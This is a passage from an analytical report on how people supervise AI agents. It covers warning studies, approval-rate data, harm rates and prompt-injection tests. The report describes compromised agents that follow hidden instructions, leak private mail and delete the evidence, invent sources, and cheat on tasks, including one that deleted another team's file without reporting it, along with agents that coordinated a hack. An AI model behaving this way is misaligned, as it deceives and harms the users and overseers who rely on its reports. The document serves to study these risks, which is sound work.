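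Many people want to be rid of tedious work and would let an agent do it if it asks before committing them to anything. The hobbyists who post about OpenClaw chose to use it, so there is no reason to expect a general sample of people to share their excitement.

### Before the task and during it

Across surveys with different sponsors and samples, people are more willing to let an agent search and compare options than send messages, make payments or submit applications. That ranking would help a company decide which actions should require approval by default. The exact percentages are less reliable because they shift with the question's wording and the company it mentions.

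It is much harder to infer what someone will do when a prompt appears. People answering a questionnaire can say they want to approve an agent's actions without spending any time approving them. If an agent asked for approval 60 times a day and its user spent ten seconds reading each prompt, that would take ten minutes a day. None of these surveys included a question about whether the final say was worth that much time. A questionnaire also makes the risky action obvious by describing it, whereas during a task the same action may appear in a prompt that looks like dozens of earlier, harmless ones. Anthropic's records show that users of its agents approve nearly every request, though those users might well have told a pollster that they wanted the final say.

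Some people give agents access that many others say they would refuse. JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents from shopping with card details that its customers gave them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Those customers may belong to the half who are comfortable with this, so the case does not prove that anyone acted against their stated preference. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about their limits and then watch the same people use an agent.

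Wheeler and colleagues point out that preferences can also change with experience, and their participants never saw the agents make mistakes or save them time. A user might relax their limits after months of good service, or tighten them after one bad email. Siegler, the columnist who stopped checking his inbox once his agents had proved reliable, kept his rule against letting them write emails. He only had to decide once, in advance, to withhold the task, whereas someone who lets an agent write emails and means to check each one has to decide to check every time.

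## Experiments on whether users notice danger and heed warnings

Researchers study how people respond to warnings by staging a danger during a task and recording what they do. These experiments have used web browsers since at least 2006 and have recently begun to use AI agents.

### Warnings in web browsers

A browser warning, like a permission prompt, appears while someone is trying to do something else. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) recruited 60 people in Pittsburgh for what they called a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from an eBay shop. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a fake email in the shop's name with a link to a fake login page. All but two participants followed at least one link, and most of them then saw a browser warning.

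| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 0% |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 45% |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 90% |
| None | 10 | 90% |

The passive warning was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident. It worked no better than no warning. The interrupting warnings blocked the page until people chose to leave or go on. The groups were small and depended on which browser people already used, but chance could hardly explain a difference as large as 0 out of 20 versus 9 out of 10.

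Familiarity may explain why Internet Explorer's interrupting warning did worse than Firefox's. Half of the people shown it said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer showed a similar page for expired website certificates, a less serious problem. Participants who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it (a correlation of 0.51), and one of them explained, "Oh, I always ignore those".

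Some people obeyed the warnings without understanding them. Of those who left the fake sites, 32% thought their orders would be cancelled, so they still believed the email. The warning also protected two others who never read it. They closed the warning page, clicked the link again four or five times and gave up because they thought the site was broken.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied behaviour outside the laboratory, using records of more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to people who shared their usage data. For each type of warning, they calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

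| Warning about | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded the serious warnings, many more than the laboratory studies had suggested. They dismissed certificate warnings far more often, and had some reason to. A certificate warning may only mean that a website's owner set the site up badly, whereas warnings about malicious software and phishing are hardly ever false alarms.

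Design probably explains part of the gap between the two browsers. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. This would raise Chrome's click-through rate even if its users were as careful as Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt also thought Chrome users might pay less attention to each warning because they saw more of them.

### How repetition dulls attention

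The brain starts to tune out a warning almost immediately. In one brain-scanning study, activity in visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure (quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, 2015). The study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), found that people habituate much less to a warning that keeps changing its appearance.

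In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation over a longer period, scanning 15 people and tracking their eye movements on five consecutive days. Attention to the warnings fell during each session and over the week, and recovered only partly overnight.

In a second experiment, 102 students installed and reviewed three apps each weekday on their own phones for three weeks. They used an app store that the researchers secretly ran, and before each installation the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students never to install an app that requested any of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and tested them on these four beforehand. At first the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design for the permission list rejected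 55%, while those who saw a changing design rejected 76%.

This is strong evidence that habituation changes what people do, because Vance and colleagues assigned the designs at random. Boredom with the study would have affected both groups, so the 21-point difference at the end most likely comes from the warning's appearance. The students still cared about the risks at the end, rating their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

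The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, whereas a programmer's agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments showing that people who have learned to ignore routine notifications may also ignore a security warning they have never seen before. Changing how the warning looked or how people had to respond to it reduced the problem. Users may therefore ignore a permission prompt for a dangerous action the first time it appears if it looks like the harmless ones.

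### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their agent against them. The 303 participants, recruited online, were mostly young and highly educated, and about four in ten worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The instructions presented the tasks as ordinary work and did not reveal that every agent was compromised.

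| Task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose the best job candidate | Overrated one candidate because of hidden text in a CV |
| Compare travel options | Added $10 to one company's fare |
| Write a medical report | Greatly exaggerated a patient's depression score |
| Assess a job candidate's code | Misjudged it because of a planted comment |
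| Recommend a software package | Recommended a malicious imitation |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Mentioned the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Review and answer emails | Sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Answer a question using web sources | Switched off its search tool and invented its sources |

Each participant received one of three warnings. An opening notice appeared once, before the tasks, like a cookie banner. A constant reminder consisted of an icon and a short warning beside every response from the agent. An interrupting alert appeared when the agent produced something suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

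The researchers then asked whether anything in the agent's work had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of tasks with the opening notice, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. But they correctly identified the problem in only 2.7% of tasks with the opening notice and 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

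Li and colleagues present these figures as shares of participants, but the percentages are only possible as shares of tasks. The results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60 people. In the group of 183, no whole number of people rounds to 8.6%, but 47 of the group's 549 tasks does. A higher share of people, 85 of 303 (28%), noticed something at least once.

The interrupting alert's advantage over the opening notice is probably not due to chance, but its smaller advantage over the constant reminder (45 of 180 tasks against 36 of 180) could be. The experiment is therefore good evidence that warning people during the work helps more than warning them beforehand, but weak evidence that interrupting them makes them notice more than constantly reminding them does.

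The reported group sizes also conflict. The methods section describes random assignment to balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60, which such an assignment would almost never produce. If the researchers tested the groups at different times or recruited them differently, the warning may not have been the only difference between them.

Every group received a warning, so the experiment cannot show how much the opening notice helped. But only 24% of the people who received the notice confirmed having seen it, so 8.6% is probably close to the rate at which people would notice with no warning.

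Every participant worked with a compromised agent, so someone who answered "unsure" every time would have scored 100% for noticing. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect general suspicion. The rise in correct identifications is better evidence, although an alert that appears just after suspicious output also shows people where to look.

### Task focus and the cost of checking

People overlook even warnings they see only once, so habituation cannot fully explain missed warnings. Li and colleagues attribute the misses to users' focus on their task. One participant reported noticing no risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". Someone choosing between job candidates is thinking about qualifications and has little reason to wonder whether a CV contains instructions for the agent.

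In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants do programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic tests missed, and sometimes visibly failed the tests. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the defects that the tests had missed, even when they were highly confident. Many had checked the code, but only in a general way that could not have revealed the defect.

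Users are even less likely to notice danger after an AI has worked well for them. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user described checking a system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. When an agent quietly forwards private mail, the user sees no such error to prompt more care.

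Even when a warning gets someone's attention, they still have to find out what is wrong. The interrupting alert helped much more in some of the nine tasks than in others:

| Task | Noticed with opening notice | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel options | 7.9% | 15% |
| Emails | 9.3% | 15% |

These figures are rough. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is about three people. But Li and colleagues have a plausible explanation for them. Spotting a strange spelling in a letter or looking up an invented source takes little effort. To discover the inflated fare, someone would have to look up the price elsewhere. In the email task, the agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so there was little left to find.

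Permission prompts can be just as hard to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the prompt gave the user too little information. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. A careful user would have to read and understand the file before approving the command, perhaps dozens of times a day.

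### Warnings that reassure

Warnings sometimes made people trust the agents more. Participants who received the constant reminder or the interrupting alert but noticed nothing wrong often said that their trust in AI had increased. One IT professional said that the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after security.

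This is reasonable if the system catches and blocks the danger, but in the experiment the alert only told people to look for themselves. Someone who looked briefly and found nothing could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. People missed the deception in three-quarters of the tasks with the interrupting alert, so the warning may have helped a minority and reassured many of the rest.

The ratings of how pleasant the agents were to use fit this explanation. Among people who received the interrupting alert, those who missed the deception gave an average of 4.59 out of 5, and those who noticed something gave 3.96. Li and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that users value the interruption. But the alert had failed to protect the group that gave the higher ratings, so a company that judged its warnings by customer satisfaction could keep a bad one.

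People with little trust in the agent's work noticed something odd in 23% of tasks, compared with 7% for everyone else. Participants rated their trust after the task, so some probably trusted the agent less because they had noticed a problem, and the difference does not prove that distrust makes people observant.

### The claim that technical experts did worse

Li and colleagues also report an "Expert's Paradox", in which participants with advanced IT or coding skills noticed something odd less often than the others. With the opening notice, they did so in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for the others.

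This group included 69 technical experts and 114 other people, who did three tasks each, so the percentages represent 14 of 207 tasks for the experts and 33 of 342 for the others. At the others' rate, the experts would have noticed something in about 20 tasks rather than 14. If experts and others were equally observant, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The experts also did slightly worse with the other two warnings, but combining all three groups does not make the result much more convincing.

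The most dramatic comparison has the weakest evidence behind it. None of the technical experts noticed anything wrong with the malicious software package, while 8.1% of the other participants did. Those percentages are consistent with 0 of 22 experts and 3 of 37 others.

Technical skill did not appear to give participants an advantage, and confidence did not help either. People who were confident that they could spot problems in AI output noticed something in 8.0% of tasks, compared with 8.9% for less confident people. The participants were not security researchers, so the results don't show how well someone who studies prompt injection would do.

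Akhawe and Felt found a mixed pattern in a much larger sample. They treated using Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, as a rough sign of technical skill. Linux users dismissed 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. But they dismissed 14% of Chrome's warnings about malicious software, compared with 24% for Windows users. Some technical users may be overconfident, and others may know more about when a warning matters.

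### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no damage because only the text had changed.

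Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check that replaces permission prompts in auto mode. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not decline in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

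The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but it may also have other causes. Unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point in each session, the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. For example, people who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts.

Repetition also cannot explain why the testers refused so rarely from the start. The students in the phone experiment initially rejected 87% of risky apps, but they knew exactly which permissions to refuse and could lose course credit for reviewing too many risky apps. The testers had to recognise the danger themselves while doing other work. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a short list of things never to approve may help people more than a general instruction to be careful.

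The artificial setting could have made the testers careless. They were not working on their own projects, and they may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier browser experiment in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had led them to dismiss a warning. In another experiment, 53% of participants dismissed a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. People might therefore refuse dangerous commands more often when their own files are at risk.

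Still, the testers probably recognised some of the dangerous commands, since people refuse only about 3% of prompts in real use. Approval also does not always indicate trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, and would then be useless. The result for humans is easier to believe because it fits earlier research on habituation, but an independent team should repeat the experiment with its own commands and people's own projects.

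### Changing beliefs without changing conduct

AI safety researchers usually issue warnings to change what people believe about AI, and a good talk can do that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35, and then took questions.

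Before and after the event, the researchers asked people to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

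Most of these people (54) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. The event had the largest effect on the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments. Nine of them raised their estimates, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already very worried. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. Some people may have raised their answer the second time because they guessed what the speaker hoped for. There was no comparison group, and Soares helped to analyse the effect of his own talk. Even so, an hour of discussion seems to have changed opinions more than the short texts in Field's experiment, which had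 little effect.

Kestin and Soares did not measure whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. There is little reason to expect that a higher estimate of extinction risk would make someone check an agent's emails more carefully, since checking emails or reading permission prompts would not prevent extinction.

Knowing about dangers that are more relevant may not make people careful either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of practices that worried them, were more likely than other respondents to often approve some types of action without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also did this. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete files without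 leaving a trace in the code.

This result is the opposite of what one would expect if awareness reliably led to caution, but it does not show that hearing about incidents makes developers careless. The heaviest users of agents probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. The developers also reported their own habits, and Wu and colleagues did not recruit a representative sample.

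Li and colleagues go further and argue that their participants knew which tasks were risky but did not act on that knowledge. Participants gave the medical task the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, but noticed the deception in only 7.3% of cases. However, the published questionnaire shows that participants learned of the manipulation before they rated its severity. This weakens the argument, because they may not have thought about the danger while they were working.

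Among participants who noticed something when shown the constant reminder or the interrupting alert, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. The study had just revealed a series of attacks to them, so this was easy to say. The researchers did not check whether they used agents more carefully a month later.

### How much warnings change conduct

Warnings change behavior most when they stop people just before they do something dangerous and give them an easy way out. In the 2008 shopping experiment, such warnings cut the share of people who gave their details to a fake site from 90% to 45% or even zero. Warnings that people could overlook made no detectable difference.

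Nobody has shown an effect that large for AI agents. The interrupting alert raised correct identification by about 15 points, but people still failed to identify the problem in more than four-fifths of tasks. They also identified problems in a questionnaire, which doesn't show whether they would have stopped the agent or rejected its work. Anthropic measured a decision but didn't compare different prompts. A prompt that explained the consequences or looked different for dangerous actions might have done much better than 13.6%.

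False alarms could make agent warnings harder to design well than browser warnings. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and an alert catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 100. Users would soon learn that the alert was usually wrong. Participants in the nine tasks could not learn this, because every agent they used was compromised.

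None of these experiments followed people for weeks or months as they used a personal agent with their own email. None measured how much money or private information a warning protected, or whether a news story about a security flaw led people to withdraw an agent's access. Researchers could test the effect of a news story by giving half of a group of users, chosen at random, an article about a real incident and the rest an article about something else. A month later, they could compare which permissions each group had left on.

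## Records of how agents are supervised and how often they do harm

Companies that sell AI agents can observe how people supervise them on their own projects over months, outside surveys and staged attacks. The companies' usage records do not show what a user was thinking, or whether the work caused trouble after the session ended. Anthropic has published several sets of figures, mostly about its programming agent, Claude Code. They describe software work much better than they describe email.

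### More auto-approval and more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between one message from its user and the next.

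People may use auto-approve more because they have had no trouble and have become complacent about checking. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users switch from approving actions to monitoring them, which would also explain the increase in interruptions.

But interruptions could rise even if people were supervising less. Someone who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, whereas someone on auto-approve can only interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports an average of around ten actions per user message. If five of those ten raised a prompt, and the user refused 3% of prompts (the overall rate for Claude Code), the user would refuse at least one prompt in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵), in addition to interrupting 5% of turns. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns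 and sees no prompts would step in about half as often. Five prompts per turn is a guess, but the example shows that the published figures are compatible with less supervision overall.

People also interrupted agents for reasons that had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections surely prevented damage, but fear of damage was not among the five most common reasons.

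The figures also don't show that individual users changed. They include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, and some people who had a bad experience may have quit early. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code at the time required new users to approve each action by default.

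People sometimes step in less often because a better agent needs less correction, not because they are neglecting supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also helps people supervise it by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

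To find out whether experienced users are complacent or watchful, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record which actions they interrupt. Watchful users should stop a growing share of dangerous actions before the damage is done, while complacent users would interrupt slow or disappointing work and let dangerous actions run. Knowing whether the user was at the screen would also help. With users' prior consent, researchers could also insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands at random points in real sessions. Anthropic's August change to the default setting offers another check. If people who joined just after the change interrupt much more than people who joined just before it, when both have equally little experience, the setting explains more of the pattern than learning does.

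### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post had put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so neither the user nor an automated check reviews each action.

Many of the remaining users have weakened the prompts in other ways. About 62% had at some point used the bypass setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. By June, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some of these commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command.

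Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate would be high even if everyone read every prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a careful user who refused only that one would approve 99.9% of prompts, and a user who never read them would approve 100%. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000. If danger is that rare, most refusals must have other reasons, such as a command that is harmless but not what the user wanted.

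An overall approval rate does not show how often people approve dangerous prompts, which is what would indicate carelessness. The experiment in which 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of planted commands is better evidence of inattention, despite its artificial setting.

The 39% figure shows that users read some of what the agent presents to them, but plans differ from permission prompts in more than how often they appear. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which users have opinions about, and rejecting it may only mean asking for a better one. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern how to do the work, which people have largely left to the agent. The difference between 39% and 3% may therefore be due as much to what people want to decide as to fatigue.

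The bypass figure is harder to dismiss, because those users gave up the chance to refuse any of the agent's actions. But some of them may have run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. Anthropic does not give a separate figure for these users.

### How much harm the records contain

Light supervision is alarming only if unsupervised agents do enough harm. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a search or sending a message) from agents its customers had built. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

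Irreversible actions are not necessarily harmful. Most emails to customers, for example, do no damage. But a typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, so a rate of 0.8% would mean roughly one irreversible action every three sessions. This is only a rough estimate, because the percentage comes from customers' agents and the session length from Claude Code. Nearly half of the sampled actions were software engineering, where people can often test work and undo it, so the share would probably be higher for an agent that answers email.

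People in the sample also seemed to be less involved in harder tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

To measure harm directly, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Scores of 7 or higher counted as serious harm, and deleting rows from a company's live database was an example of a 7. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

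Both percentages come from sessions that safety systems had flagged as suspicious, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. Comparing them is also doubtful, because users chose their own settings. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. If people follow that advice, the sessions with manual approval contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

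Flagging could also make the two settings look different when they are equally dangerous. Suppose both produce ten seriously harmful sessions in the same amount of use, but the safety systems flag 160 sessions with manual approval and 420 with automated review. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with automated review. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions each setting had before flagging, and ideally assign the settings at random.

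OpenAI has given something closer to an overall rate, though only for its own staff. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is no more than one alert in 20,000 runs. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both missed.

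Public complaints give a much worse impression. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from programmers' sites and discussion forums. An AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe and 618 (17.1%) as significant. The reports are unverified, and the percentages are shares of complaints, not of all sessions.

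Averages can also hide a rare event that matters more than thousands of small ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over several days during a test in July 2026.

### Prompt injection tests

Usage records are a poor guide to prompt injection because most users have probably never faced a serious attack. Testers can instead attack models deliberately. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios on several models, using software available on 17 July 2026. The testers ran each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or stolen data.

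None of the attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when the automated check was on. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time (42 of 720) with a comparable check, and 19.03% of the time (137 of 720) with full access and no check.

Most of Claude's resistance must have come from the models themselves rather than the automated check. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which the check reduced to zero.

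The lack of successful attacks does not rule out risk, either. Ten runs of one scenario closely resemble each other, so 72 is a safer sample size than 720. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes across all 72 would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence. But they were not a random sample, because Trajectory Labs had tuned them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. It did not share them with Anthropic beforehand. It also used its own browser connection for both companies' agents, which left out protections that the companies build into theirs. OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

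A few weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger designed an attack specifically for Opus 5 with the automated check on, and got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, as Constantin reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026). Both results can be right, because Trajectory Labs tested the models against a fixed set of attacks they had not seen, while Rehberger, like a real attacker, could study one product and keep adjusting his attack until it worked.

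Whether an attack on an AI model succeeds depends heavily on the attacker, according to figures from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for security and safety. It holds public contests in which people try to break through models' safeguards, including by prompt injection. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of its test results, lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once if every attempt had a 2.8% chance. A skilled minority evidently accounts for most of the successes, so the average rate understates what one of them could do to a particular mailbox.

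### How often agents cheat

Agents also cheat, as the gym customer's booking assistant did, by taking shortcuts that aren't allowed or that make an unfinished task look finished. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, an email agent asked to deal with the inbox could simply mark every message as read.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. These are some of the scores from the tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026:

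| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not cheat more than GPT-6.2 Sol. But the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be chance. Two people who both say they use "an AI agent" may be using systems whose cheating rates differ more than tenfold under the same conditions, and each may generalise from the one they use.

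A model that does well on one hazard can do badly on another. No attack in the July tests succeeded against Opus 5 with the automated check on, but the model cheated in about one in seven runs. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, according to Faisal, but several other models cheated less than they did. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, the industry it grades.

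The scores are not rates for everyday use, and the same model's score may change with the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 88% without reducing success on the tasks.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A person running one agent could therefore see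 very different behaviour from a company running a large team of agents on the same model.

### Five hundred quiet sessions

Nobody can yet combine these figures into one rate of serious harm per session, but hypothetical rates can show what a user and a researcher would each see. The user has had 500 sessions without serious harm, and the researcher can examine 10 million sessions. The calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that people notice harm when it happens.

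| Sessions with serious harm | Chance that 500 sessions all go well | Expected cases in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 100 |

A user who has run 500 sessions without serious harm can be confident that it happens in fewer than one session in 100, and is right to disbelieve security researchers if they seem to predict harm that often. But 500 sessions hardly help to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 51 to 49. A researcher with records of 10 million sessions would see about 1,000 cases at the higher rate or 100 at the lower, and could easily tell which rate was correct.

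Even if the user and the researcher agreed on the rate of serious harm, they could reasonably differ in how much it concerned them. At one in 10,000 sessions, the user has about a 5% chance of serious harm in the next 500. If each session saves ten minutes, the user also saves 83 hours, and a sensible person might accept that risk, especially for work with good backups. The researcher is looking at 1,000 cases, some of which hurt bystanders who saved no time.

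Programmers and researchers will also hear different stories. Among 100,000 people with 500 sessions each, nearly 5,000 would have suffered serious harm and the other 95,000 or so would have none to report. A programmer with a dozen colleagues who use agents will probably know nobody who was seriously harmed, or one person at most. A researcher who collects incident reports could read about a new case every day for years.

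The assumption that sessions are independent is the weakest part of this, because many agents share the same model and therefore the same flaws. Suppose a million users each have a one in 1,000 chance of losing their mailbox each year. If their losses are unrelated, about 1,000 people lose their mail every year, and anyone who keeps count will soon discover the problem. If the whole risk comes from one flaw that attackers would exploit everywhere at once, there is a 99% chance of no losses in ten years, but when the attack comes, all million users lose their mail. Each user's risk is the same in both cases, but in the second, even complete records would show no losses until the attack, so a researcher could learn of the danger beforehand only by looking for the flaw.

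## Two episodes of 2026: the spread of OpenClaw and the autumn warnings

Two waves of warnings about AI agents in 2026 give a rough idea of how people respond to alarm. In the first months of the year, security researchers warned about OpenClaw. In late summer and autumn, AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other companies' systems during tests, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction. There is some evidence of what people did after the first wave and polling on what they thought after the second, but there is no good data on both for either wave.

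### How OpenClaw spread

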